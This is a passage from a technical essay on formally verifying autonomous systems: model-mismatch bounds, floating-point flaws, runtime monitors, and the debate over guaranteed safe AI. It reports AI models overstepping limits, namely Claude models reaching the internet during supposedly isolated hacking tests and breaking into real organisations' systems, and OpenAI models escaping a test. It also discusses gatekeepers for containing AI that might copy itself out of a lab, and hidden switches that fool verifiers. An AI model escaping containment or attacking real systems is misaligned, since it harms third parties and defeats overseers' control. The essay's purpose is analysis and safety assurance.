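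A model that matches the physical system at the time of the proof can also become inaccurate later. For example, if a hospital replaced its scanner, a diagnostic network might receive images with a different contrast from those in its verified model. Changes after deployment can make any other part of the model inaccurate too. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, warns that the surroundings of autonomous systems evolve and may change abruptly. It concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and should ideally adapt as that context changes.

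### Which assumptions researchers write down

The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how much attention each kind of assumption receives. They read 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control, and 25 on checking and correcting systems in operation. From these they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then tagged each assumption by subject, using more than one tag where necessary, for a total of 637 tags.

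| Group of assumptions | Share of tags | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the mathematical form of the model, its fidelity, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, other agents, human behaviour, faults, outside tools |
| Physical | 18.7% | dynamics, limits of motors and brakes, starting conditions, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | sensor noise and delay, reliability of learned perception |

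Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of the guarantee tags. Safety often depends on perception, since a car cannot avoid an obstacle it has not detected. Yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (that a workable plan exists). Li and colleagues conclude that researchers often leave the connection between perception and safety unstated.

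The percentages are based on tag counts, but an assumption that appears once in a paper can matter more than ten others. The survey gave some assumptions about perception and timing a modelling tag because they were hidden inside larger models. It excluded research on human interaction, scheduling and security, so it provides little evidence of how often researchers in those fields state their assumptions. The low figure for sensing is still concerning because engineers cannot test unstated assumptions.

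One paper in the sample, by Yang, gives a safety guarantee that holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer could check this assumption against a log from the real sensor. The corresponding assumption for the taxiing aircraft is that the generator can produce nearly every image the camera will deliver, which is much harder to check.

### How fast a small error can grow

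A small error in the equations of motion can have a large effect, because each moment's error carries over into the next. A standard calculation limits the damage. Let x be the state of the real system and y the state of the model. Both start from the same point and obey

dx/dt = f(x)  and  dy/dt = g(y).

Suppose that f and g never differ by more than d at the same state. Suppose also that g has Lipschitz constant L, which means that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. With L = 1 per second, two states a metre apart have rates of change that differ by at most one metre per second. (This L has nothing to do with the wheelbase in the taxiing equations.) The separation s = |x − y| then satisfies

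ds/dt ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d + Ls.

The d comes from the model's error, and Ls from the tendency of two states that already differ to move further apart. Since s starts at zero, solving this gives

s(T) ≤ (d/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

If L = 1 per second and the error d is 0.05 metres per second, the real and modelled positions can be at most 0.32 metres apart after two seconds and 0.95 metres apart after three. If a proof shows that the modelled aircraft always has half a metre to spare, that margin is guaranteed to cover the real aircraft for only about 2.4 seconds. Halving the model's error would extend this only to about 3.0 seconds.

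Over the 16 seconds of the taxiing proof, the same formula would allow a separation of more than 400 kilometres, though the aircraft covers only 80 metres in that time. The bound is loose because L doesn't account for whether nearby paths converge or spread apart. A working controller makes them converge by steering the aircraft back towards the centreline. If they converge at a rate of at least c, the same argument gives ds/dt ≤ d − cs, and the separation never exceeds d/c. With c = 1 per second, that is 5 centimetres, however long the aircraft taxis. But the aircraft steers back only if the network interprets the camera images correctly, so a sensing error can remove the convergence that keeps small errors in the dynamics harmless.

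Many models are probabilistic, and for these there is a simpler bound. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. Suppose that, from every state, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the real one. It is then possible to run the model and the real system side by side so that, as long as they are in the same state, they take the same next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they part company at some point in H steps is at most Hε. A failure that happens in reality but not in the model requires them to have parted, so

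P(real failure) ≤ P(failure in the model) + Hε.

Suppose a proof gives a failure probability of 10^−6 over 100 steps, and ε is 10^−4. The bound for the real system is 10^−6 + 100 × 10^−4, or about 10^−2. Almost all of this comes from the mismatch, so lowering the proven probability to 10^−9 would make no practical difference. With the original proof, ε would have to be 10^−8 to bring the bound down to two in a million.

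Measuring ε is hard, partly because bounding the probability of a rare event takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that one particular event has a probability below 10^−4, engineers need about 30,000 independent observations in which it never happens. At one step per second, that takes more than eight hours of taxiing, and a bound of 10^−8 would take more than nine years. Total variation also covers every possible event from every state, including states the aircraft rarely visits.

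Images make the problem worse. Even a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^308 possible values, so a camera will practically never deliver an image that the generator reproduces exactly. If ε is measured on whole images, it could be close to 1 even if all the differences were harmless. Engineers can compare coarser descriptions instead. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts the output of TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network, into a few discrete positions and models the aircraft as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. This makes the probabilities easier to estimate, but engineers then have to show that the coarser description keeps everything relevant to safety. The estimates also reflect the weather and light in which the data was collected, and these conditions may change.

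### A verified racing car in a real corridor

Ivanov and colleagues tested the effect of a sensing mismatch by driving their controllers in a real corridor with right-angled turns. The car measures its distance from the walls with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays and records how far each one travels. A neural network turns these distances into steering commands. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve such networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. They used only 21 of the sensor's 1,081 rays because their verification tool, Verisig, could handle no more than about 40.

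The property to prove was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to get round one corner. Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve networks, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. The model computed each ray's length from the geometry of the walls and assumed that every ray came back.

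In a real corridor, a shiny surface can deflect a sensor's ray, so the sensor detects no wall in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues therefore tested each network in ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is easier to satisfy than the proved property.

| Safe runs | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
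|---|---|---|
| Seven verified networks | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five networks without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Two of the verified networks did especially badly in the uncovered corridor, where one had no safe runs out of ten and the other had two. Their proofs were still correct for a corridor without reflections. Covering the reflective surfaces did not remove every LiDAR fault, and the remaining faults also caused crashes.

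Ivanov and colleagues take the results in the covered corridor as a sign that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour. Their totals do not show this, because networks without a proof did about as well there as verified ones, at 90% against 91%. The totals do support the view that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects. In the uncovered corridor, the training method made more difference than the proof. Networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, while those trained with DDPG, an older algorithm, were safe in 22 of 60.

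Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could reproduce the failures in simulation. When they removed five rays near the corner, one of the verified DDPG networks stayed safe in only 24% of runs, while two verified TD3 networks stayed safe in 75% and 83%. But they could not train a network that handled such faults well. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later studied the same problem by comparing ideal scans with real ones from the same positions and treating the reflections as adversarial noise.

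### Safe answers and unsafe flights

Ivanov and colleagues verified the network and the car together, as a closed loop in which each steering command affects the next sensor reading. Many other proofs cover only the network. These proofs often use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a large table of manoeuvres, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Each network outputs either a command for a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or an indication that no turn is necessary.

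One much-studied property requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still allow a collision, because the turn may come too late or a later command may reverse it. Whether the aircraft collide depends on how they move between commands.

To check the whole loop, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so there were only finitely many inputs. They then started from every near-collision, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. If a path led back to a starting point outside the system's range of 10 nautical miles, the system was unsafe.

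The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the cases without the rounding, the original networks failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, ideal turns and an intruder that never manoeuvres, all of which favour the prototype. Real conditions would include these easy cases as well as harder ones, so the failure is strong evidence against the prototype, whereas success would have been much weaker evidence in its favour.

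Random testing would have been a poor substitute. In level flight, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for one range of conditions, with the aircraft guided by the networks flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof covers the networks with the rounding step in place and checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a near-collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

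### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

Jia and Rinard examined robustness, the property that no image within a small distance of a given image receives a different label. They used the verifier MIPVerify on networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just certify it as robust. Near that limit, a rounding error is enough to change the label, so they made tiny random changes to the pixels until the network gave a wrong answer.

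Jia and Rinard tried this with 32 images from each of the two collections on five versions of the network software, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The five versions were mathematically equivalent but rounded differently. The most vulnerable version, which used a fast method called Winograd convolution, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. Because Jia and Rinard chose images as close to the limit as possible, the success rate of about a quarter doesn't estimate how often ordinary certificates fail.

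*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that the order of operations alone can invalidate a proof. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. Written as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the same sum gives 1. Szász and colleagues hid sums like these in a digit-recognising network as switches. One version was right 98.11% of the time on one setup and 0.11% of the time on another. With one software library on an ordinary processor, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to trigger the switches. A routine change of settings after deployment could therefore make a verified network useless.

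Each of the eight verifiers tested, some in several configurations, missed at least two of the hidden switches. One switch was so hard to trigger that none of the eight test environments set it off. The attack requires tampering with the network, so it matters most when a company verifies a network it received from someone else.

The best evidence for honestly trained networks comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which studied a formally verified certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant like the one above to bound how fast a network's output can change. Such a certifier overestimates the network's sensitivity, and Murray tested whether the overestimate was large enough to offset rounding errors. He found false certificates only for image changes of between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the sizes people normally certify, between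 0.141 and 0.3, he found none among the test images.

Murray then rigged the networks by adding a huge number in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it magnifies the rounding error about a million times. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 370 for the CIFAR-10 network. The certifier did not account for rounding error, so it could not distinguish the rigged networks from unmodified ones.

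### Putting a camera into a proof

A verifier can calculate the worst effect of rounding because rounding follows a published standard, but no standard specifies what a camera will see on a runway. Researchers have mainly dealt with this by learning a model of the images, calculating the images from geometry, or leaving the camera out of the proof.

Katz and colleagues learned their model, and their choices in doing so affect what their taxiing proof means. They trained two small generators. One produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, a common fault in which a generator produces a few convincing images and omits the rest. A proof with that generator would have left out a large part of what the camera sees, so they used the other one. From their first verification results, they found that it often drew strange artefacts when the two extra inputs that vary the picture were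 near their limits of −1 and 1, so they narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8.

Narrowing the range was reasonable, since the artefacts did not look like a runway, and it hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. But it also removed images from the proof after the researchers had seen the results. A theorem that covers too few images is easier to prove but less useful, so Katz and colleagues' measurements of how well the generator covers the training images matter as much as the proof.

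Akinwande and colleagues replaced the unlabelled extra inputs with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a reader can tell which conditions a guarantee covers. Their best taxiing generator reached a similarity score of 0.904 (1 means identical) on simulator images not used in training, compared with 0.849 for the generator in the 2021 proof. They did not repeat the taxiing proof because Cai, Fan and Bak had already reverified that benchmark.

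Akinwande and colleagues turned to a harder problem, a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% of the starting conditions undecided in the greyscale version. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 cells of starting conditions, partly by working backwards from the crash as Bak and Tran had done. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The network could not have prevented most of these crashes, because by the benchmark's deceleration figures, even full braking could not stop the car in time from nearly a third of the starting conditions.

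This complete result uses the older, less accurate image generator, which scores only 0.449 for similarity because it gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues used their own generator, which scores 0.823, but that proof is unfinished. They have so far proved 4,677 cells safe, and 1,825 remain undecided, nearly all of them not yet analysed.

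The geometric approach uses optics, rather than a trained generator, to relate position to image. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), which studies aircraft landing, does this with a network whose weights follow directly from the properties of the camera. This model cannot include noise in the image, so it suits clean lines on a runway better than glare, dirt or rain.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, left out the camera and the network. They modelled only the taxiing aircraft's controller and motion, and calculated the weakest condition on the network's estimates that would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. "Weakest" means that the condition rules out no more than it must. Their argument has two premises:

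1. If the estimates satisfy the condition, the aircraft stays on the taxiway.
2. The camera and network together always produce estimates that satisfy the condition.

They proved the first and consider a formal proof of the second infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. Engineers now have an exact requirement to use in training and testing instead of a vague worry about images, although the mismatch remains.

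### Whether conservative models solve the problem

One remedy is for engineers to make their models pessimistic. If a model allows everything that can happen in reality, and more, a proof about the model also covers the real system. This approach has worked for rounding errors. Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and approves an image only if the correct label leads by more than that. It rejected every false certificate he had found, and it approved nothing at the normal sizes for the rigged networks.

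The share of images certified as robust fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digit network, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10. Since Murray's search had found no real counterexamples among the certified images, most of those that lost their certificates were probably still robust, but this could no longer be proved. He recovered about half of the lost certificates by measuring the rounding in a more precise run of the network, which raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. An older tool, using the same 32-bit arithmetic throughout, certified almost nothing for four of the five networks he tried it on. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified anything.

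A safety margin also has to be based on knowledge of the error it is meant to cover. Jia and Rinard reject the simple remedy of verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because without a calculation of the rounding error nobody knows whether the gap is large enough. Similarly, widening d or ε in the bounds on dynamics and probability above makes the assumption more believable, but someone still has to show that the real error stays within the bound.

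Even a correct error bound may be too large for the safety limit it is subtracted from. Subtracting the three-second error of 0.95 metres from a runway edge 10 metres away leaves most of the margin. Subtracting it from Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres would mean proving that the modelled aircraft stays within 0.55 metres of the centreline, and an aircraft that is safe in practice might not stay that close.

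Sometimes a safety property is false under pessimistic assumptions. If the racing car's model allowed five rays to vanish near a corner, the networks that crashed under those conditions could not be proved safe. That result would be correct and useful, but Ivanov and colleagues would still lack a safe controller, because they did not manage to train one that withstood the fault. Other agents are even harder to model pessimistically. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a collision-avoidance system can clearly be unsafe if the intruder is faster and manoeuvres with hostile intent. Under a model that allowed for every possible intruder, good systems would therefore fail verification along with bad ones.

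Engineers can respond by restricting how people use the system, but the restriction may make it useless. Bak and Tran's proof requires the aircraft to fly at no less than 1,000 feet per second, or about 1,100 kilometres per hour, which is faster than airliners cruise and faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly. Designers may also choose a less accurate component because it is easier to verify. In the braking study, Akinwande and colleagues compared two kinds of network for judging the distance to the obstacle. The larger one, which uses attention, had an average error of 0.17 metres. The simpler one had an average error of 0.38 metres, but they could prove 120 cells safe with it in about the time it took to prove 10 with the larger one. They used the simpler network for their main colour result.

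Another option is to change the system to fit the model. If designers keep Bak and Tran's rounding step in the finished aircraft, the networks receive only the inputs that the proof covered. Jia and Rinard similarly suggest networks whose arithmetic uses only multiples of a fixed number, spaced widely enough to remove rounding errors. Designers can sometimes change the surroundings too. When Ivanov and colleagues covered the shiny surfaces, the number of safe runs rose from 76 to 109 out of 120. An airport could repaint worn centrelines, but it cannot remove shadows, so the aircraft would also need a way to detect, while taxiing, that an assumption no longer holds.

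## Checking assumptions while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an assumption or a safety condition still holds. When it raises an alarm, the system stops relying on the guarantee and switches to a simpler fallback. A monitor on the taxiing aircraft could check for signs that the network is misjudging the aircraft's position, and an alarm could make the aircraft stop. Engineers would then not need to model every shadow and tyre mark, as long as the monitor detected the resulting errors in time.

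### Handing control to a simpler controller

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which is still central to the research agenda in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts: an unverified advanced controller, a verified safety controller, a monitor, and a verified decision module that switches between the two controllers. On the taxiing aircraft, one cycle might run as follows:

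1. The advanced controller, made up of the network and the steering rule, proposes a steering angle from the latest image.
2. The monitor checks for signs that the network's estimates are unreliable.
3. The decision module calculates whether the safety controller could still keep the aircraft on the runway if it took over one cycle later.
4. If there is no alarm and a later takeover would still work, the proposed angle goes to the wheels. Otherwise the safety controller takes over and brakes, using wheel-speed sensors instead of the camera.

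The safety controller does not have to do the same job as the advanced one. A rule that only brakes the aircraft cannot take it to its gate, but it is much easier to verify than a network that reads images. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even the safety controller needs no advance proof if the system checks commands as it runs.

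Stopping is not always safe, since a stopped aircraft may block a runway that another aircraft needs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out a similar gap in self-driving cars, where runtime checks mainly cover immediate dangers like collisions and not whether the car can still complete its route.

### The time a switch takes

The safety controller helps only if it takes over early enough. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline when the network starts to fail. Suppose also, for illustration, that the monitor takes two seconds to raise an alarm and that the brakes reduce the speed by 1 metre per second every second. Before it stops, the aircraft travels

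5 × 2 + 5² / (2 × 1) = 22.5 metres,

of which 22.5 × sin 10°, or 3.9 metres, is sideways. To stay on a runway that extends 10 metres either side of the centreline, it must be within 6.1 metres of the line when the failure begins. It could not meet Boeing's 1.5-metre limit even if it started on the line. At half the speed, the sideways distance falls to 1.4 metres, so the aircraft might have to taxi slowly all the time just to keep the fallback useful.

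Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, built this requirement into a controller that computes a normal plan and a fallback plan at every step, both beginning with the same command. If an alarm comes at the next step, the system has already taken the first step of a workable fallback. In one simulation, a drone whose emergency plan was to land had to cross a busy road. It slowed down before the road until it found a plan that would let it land on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, landed the drone on the road.

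They also simulated a taxiing aircraft whose network was trained only on data from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately got worse, and without a monitor the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. A monitor with a 5% risk tolerance and braking as the fallback raised almost no alarms without a real perception error. More than 80% of the runs it interrupted would have ended in failure, and the others were stopped unnecessarily.

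### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Most guarantees depend on several assumptions, and one monitor is unlikely to cover them all. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for combining several monitors. Engineers first verify the system and write the conditions under which the proof applies as a logical formula. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it so that assumptions rated at 0.9 hold about 90% of the time. Finally, they combine the probabilities according to the formula.

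If the taxiing aircraft also had satellite positioning, its formula might be

(C ∨ G) ∧ M ∧ S,

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". C stands for an accurate camera estimate, G for an accurate satellite position, M for motion that follows the equations, and S for a starting position that the proof covers.

Suppose three assumptions must all hold, and each has a 0.98 probability of holding. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, 0.06, so the probability that all three hold is at least 0.94. Independence is hard to establish, but assuming it would barely change the result, since 0.98³ is also about 0.94. The number of assumptions matters more. With ten, the lower bound falls to 0.80, and independence would give only 0.82.

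Independence matters much more for alternatives such as C and G. If the camera and the satellite receiver each fail 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both would fail at once in 1 of 2,500 cases. If a single cause, such as a power fault, caused every failure, both would fail at once in 1 of 50. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. This warning is right for alternatives but not for assumptions that must all hold, because a shared cause makes their failures overlap, so they all hold more often than the product of their probabilities suggests.

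Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with two assumptions. In one, an underpowered car had 110 steps to reach the top of a hill, and first had to drive up the opposite slope to gain speed. One assumption was that the car's starting position and sensor noise were in the range the proof covered, and the other was that the car behaved as the model predicted. The researchers ran the simulation 2,002 times, and in about half the runs the hill was steeper than in the model.

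The other system was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. Its first assumption was about its current position and heading, and its second was again that the system matched the model. In each of the 194 runs, there was a 33% chance of a jammed fin. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time, so a failed assumption was a good indicator of danger in these systems.

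In the table, the score is the chance that a monitor rates a random safe moment above a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of safety and how often the system was safe.

| Monitor | Car: score | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
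| Second assumption only | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product of both | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

Every combination scored better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate need extra data, collected jointly on both monitors and the assumptions. This data helped with the underwater vehicle, but the simple product scored best for the car. Even so, when comparing a safe moment with an unsafe one, the product ranked the unsafe one as safer more than a fifth of the time.

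The monitors were also overconfident. In both systems, the product overstated the chance of safety by up to about 0.18. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but raised the calibration error to 0.31. It hardly helped for the car, because one monitor became more overconfident in the cases it rated at 90% or above. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

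### Deriving a monitor from the controller

Engineers can also calculate what to monitor. The weakest condition that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for the taxiing network's estimates can serve as a monitor.

The simplest version divides the cross-track error into three bands (left, middle and right) and the heading into three directions, which gives nine possible estimates. It allows the network to be wrong in any way. It then marks as an error any move that would take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn it by more than 35 degrees, and works backwards to find the estimates that lead to such moves. The weakest condition forbids only those estimates. For example, an aircraft in the right-hand band and pointing right must turn left at once. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so the network may give any of them, although two are wrong.

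This condition refers to the aircraft's true position, which may not be available during taxiing, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a stricter version that uses only the sequence of estimates. The resulting monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. It can work without the true position because, in the model, the estimates determine the steering commands, and the commands and starting point determine where the aircraft is. If a gust or a slipping tyre moved the real aircraft, the position inferred this way would be wrong, and the monitor might raise no alarm.

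In the model, an aircraft that aborts at every alarm never breaks either limit. To find out how often it would abort, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In their published example, the network identifies the correct band 96% of the time when the aircraft is in the middle, 32% when it is on the left, and 60% when it is on the right. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

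### False alarms and unfamiliar conditions

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained a detector to recognise images after which a simulated Cessna would leave the runway. An alarm makes the aircraft slow down or stop. A monitor that looks for unusual images may stop the aircraft when nothing is wrong. They found that unusual conditions are sometimes safer. On a clear morning, the network steering the aircraft mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered off, but at night, from the same position, the marking was too dark to cause this error.

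Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated the detector to catch a chosen share of dangerous images. Across five airports, this raised the average share it caught from 98.0% to 99.2%, but lowered the share of all images it classified correctly from 94.3% to 89.8%. At San Francisco, one of two airports left out of the training data, the calibrated detector caught 99.9% of dangerous images but classified only 72% of all images correctly in clear weather and 70% under cloud. Since it missed so few dangerous images, nearly all its errors were false alarms, which it raised on more than a quarter of all images.

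The guarantee from calibration holds only if the calibration data match the conditions of use. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, used a technique that bases a safety allowance on past errors. They measured how much their monitor overestimated a simulated self-driving car's margin of safety in each of 200 calibration runs. For 95% confidence, they set the allowance at the 191st smallest overestimate. The monitor declares the car safe only if the predicted margin is larger than the allowance. In 100 test runs with each of two controllers, the monitor wrongly declared once with one controller, and never with the other, that the car would stay in its lane. But the test runs came from the same simulator as the calibration runs, so they do not show how the monitor would perform elsewhere.

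The guarantee that Sinha and colleagues give makes this dependence explicit:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV.

Here δ is the risk tolerance and N is the number of perception failures in the calibration data. TV is the total variation distance between the failures in the calibration data and those in use. The same kind of distance was used above to measure model mismatch. With δ = 0.05 and N = 99, the bound is 0.94 if conditions stay the same. A distance of 0.2 would lower it to 0.74. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound this distance tightly without further assumptions.

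A monitor may also share a weakness with the component it checks. Chakraborty and colleagues' detector uses the same camera as the taxiing network, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. The detector also missed failures involving yellow runway lines, which were absent from its training data. Sinha and colleagues' fallback needs only the wheel-speed sensors, but the alarm that triggers it relies on the same observations as the network.

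### Proving that the monitor's code is correct

A monitor is software, so it can have bugs too. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers, and a compiler translates them into C. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built to check each translation. It proves that, for the same inputs, the C code triggers the same alarms with the same values as the original monitor.

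The tool exposed several compiler bugs. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0, so a monitor that used the sign of the cross-track error would have treated an aircraft on the centreline as being to one side. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that passed this check. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

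These proofs also have a verification boundary. They rely on the Clang compiler, a tool that simulates the compiled code, and the user-written functions that respond to an alarm. For decimal arithmetic, the tool checks only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. Scott and colleagues also distinguish verifying a monitor from validating it, where validating means checking that it enforces the intended property. A correctly compiled monitor can still check the wrong property or read a faulty sensor.

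### An assumption that nobody was monitoring

A monitor can check only assumptions that someone has written down, and even those may go unchecked. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some tests of its Claude models' hacking abilities had run with internet access, although the models had been told in their instructions that there was none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company whose test environments Anthropic used. Neither company had noticed, and in a few runs the models broke into real organisations' systems.

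On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing 141,006 of its past test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and on 24 July it identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported a fourth incident, which dated from January. The first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The assumption that tests were isolated had therefore been false in some tests for about six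 months before the company knew.

Anthropic acknowledges that checking all internet access paths before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A basic monitor for this assumption would have been easy to build, since the models got out through an open connection. A program on the test machine could have tried to contact an outside address every minute and stopped the test if it received a reply.

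## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Anthropic's models got onto the internet because nobody had checked that the test environment was sealed. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want every consequential output of a powerful AI system to be checked by mathematical proof before it can affect anything. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 position paper.

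Andrew Dickson criticised guaranteed safe AI in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, did so in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She was then helping to run Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme based on the proposal, and she now directs it.

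### A proof for each output

Under the proposal, the AI system's output, such as a week's schedule for a power grid, must pass through a gatekeeper before it can affect the world. The gatekeeper has three components. A **world model** describes mathematically what would happen if someone carried out the output. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** checks the output against the specification, relative to the world model. If the output passes, the verifier produces a certificate that other people can audit, and if it fails, the gatekeeper blocks it.

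The aim is to contain the AI system, whatever its goals, while still getting useful work out of it. Ammann has in mind systems capable enough to help criminals cause large-scale harm, or to copy themselves out of a laboratory, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone.

A quantitative guarantee is a proven limit on a probability. Ammann's example is a proof that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. Some properties, such as two subsystems never running at the same time, allow a yes-or-no proof. A weaker guarantee comes from a calculation that provably approaches a correct limit as it gets more computing time. Its figure at any given moment may be wrong, because it may not yet have found some way for the system to fail.

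The world model also has to represent what its builders do not know. For some quantities they can give probabilities. For others they may know only a range, and Ammann would let the model leave the rest open instead of guessing. Such a model is a set 𝒫 of probability distributions, and the verifier has to prove that

P(harm) ≤ δ  for every P in 𝒫.

If the real probabilities are somewhere in the set, the limit δ applies to the real system too.

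Suppose engineers know only that shadows fall across the taxiing aircraft's camera in at most 30% of runs, and that the chance of leaving the runway is at most 2% with a shadow and 0.1% without one. The overall chance of leaving the runway is then at most 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 0.67%, whatever the true frequency of shadows within that range. But if in up to 5% of runs the camera might deliver images that the model cannot describe, the engineers have to assume that anything could happen in those runs, and no proof can bring the limit below 5%.

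The case for the approach rests on four premises:

1. People can build an adequate world model.
2. They can specify harm in terms of that model.
3. Someone, or some AI system, can find the necessary proofs for large systems.
4. The proven limit also limits the risk in the real world.

### Building an adequate world model

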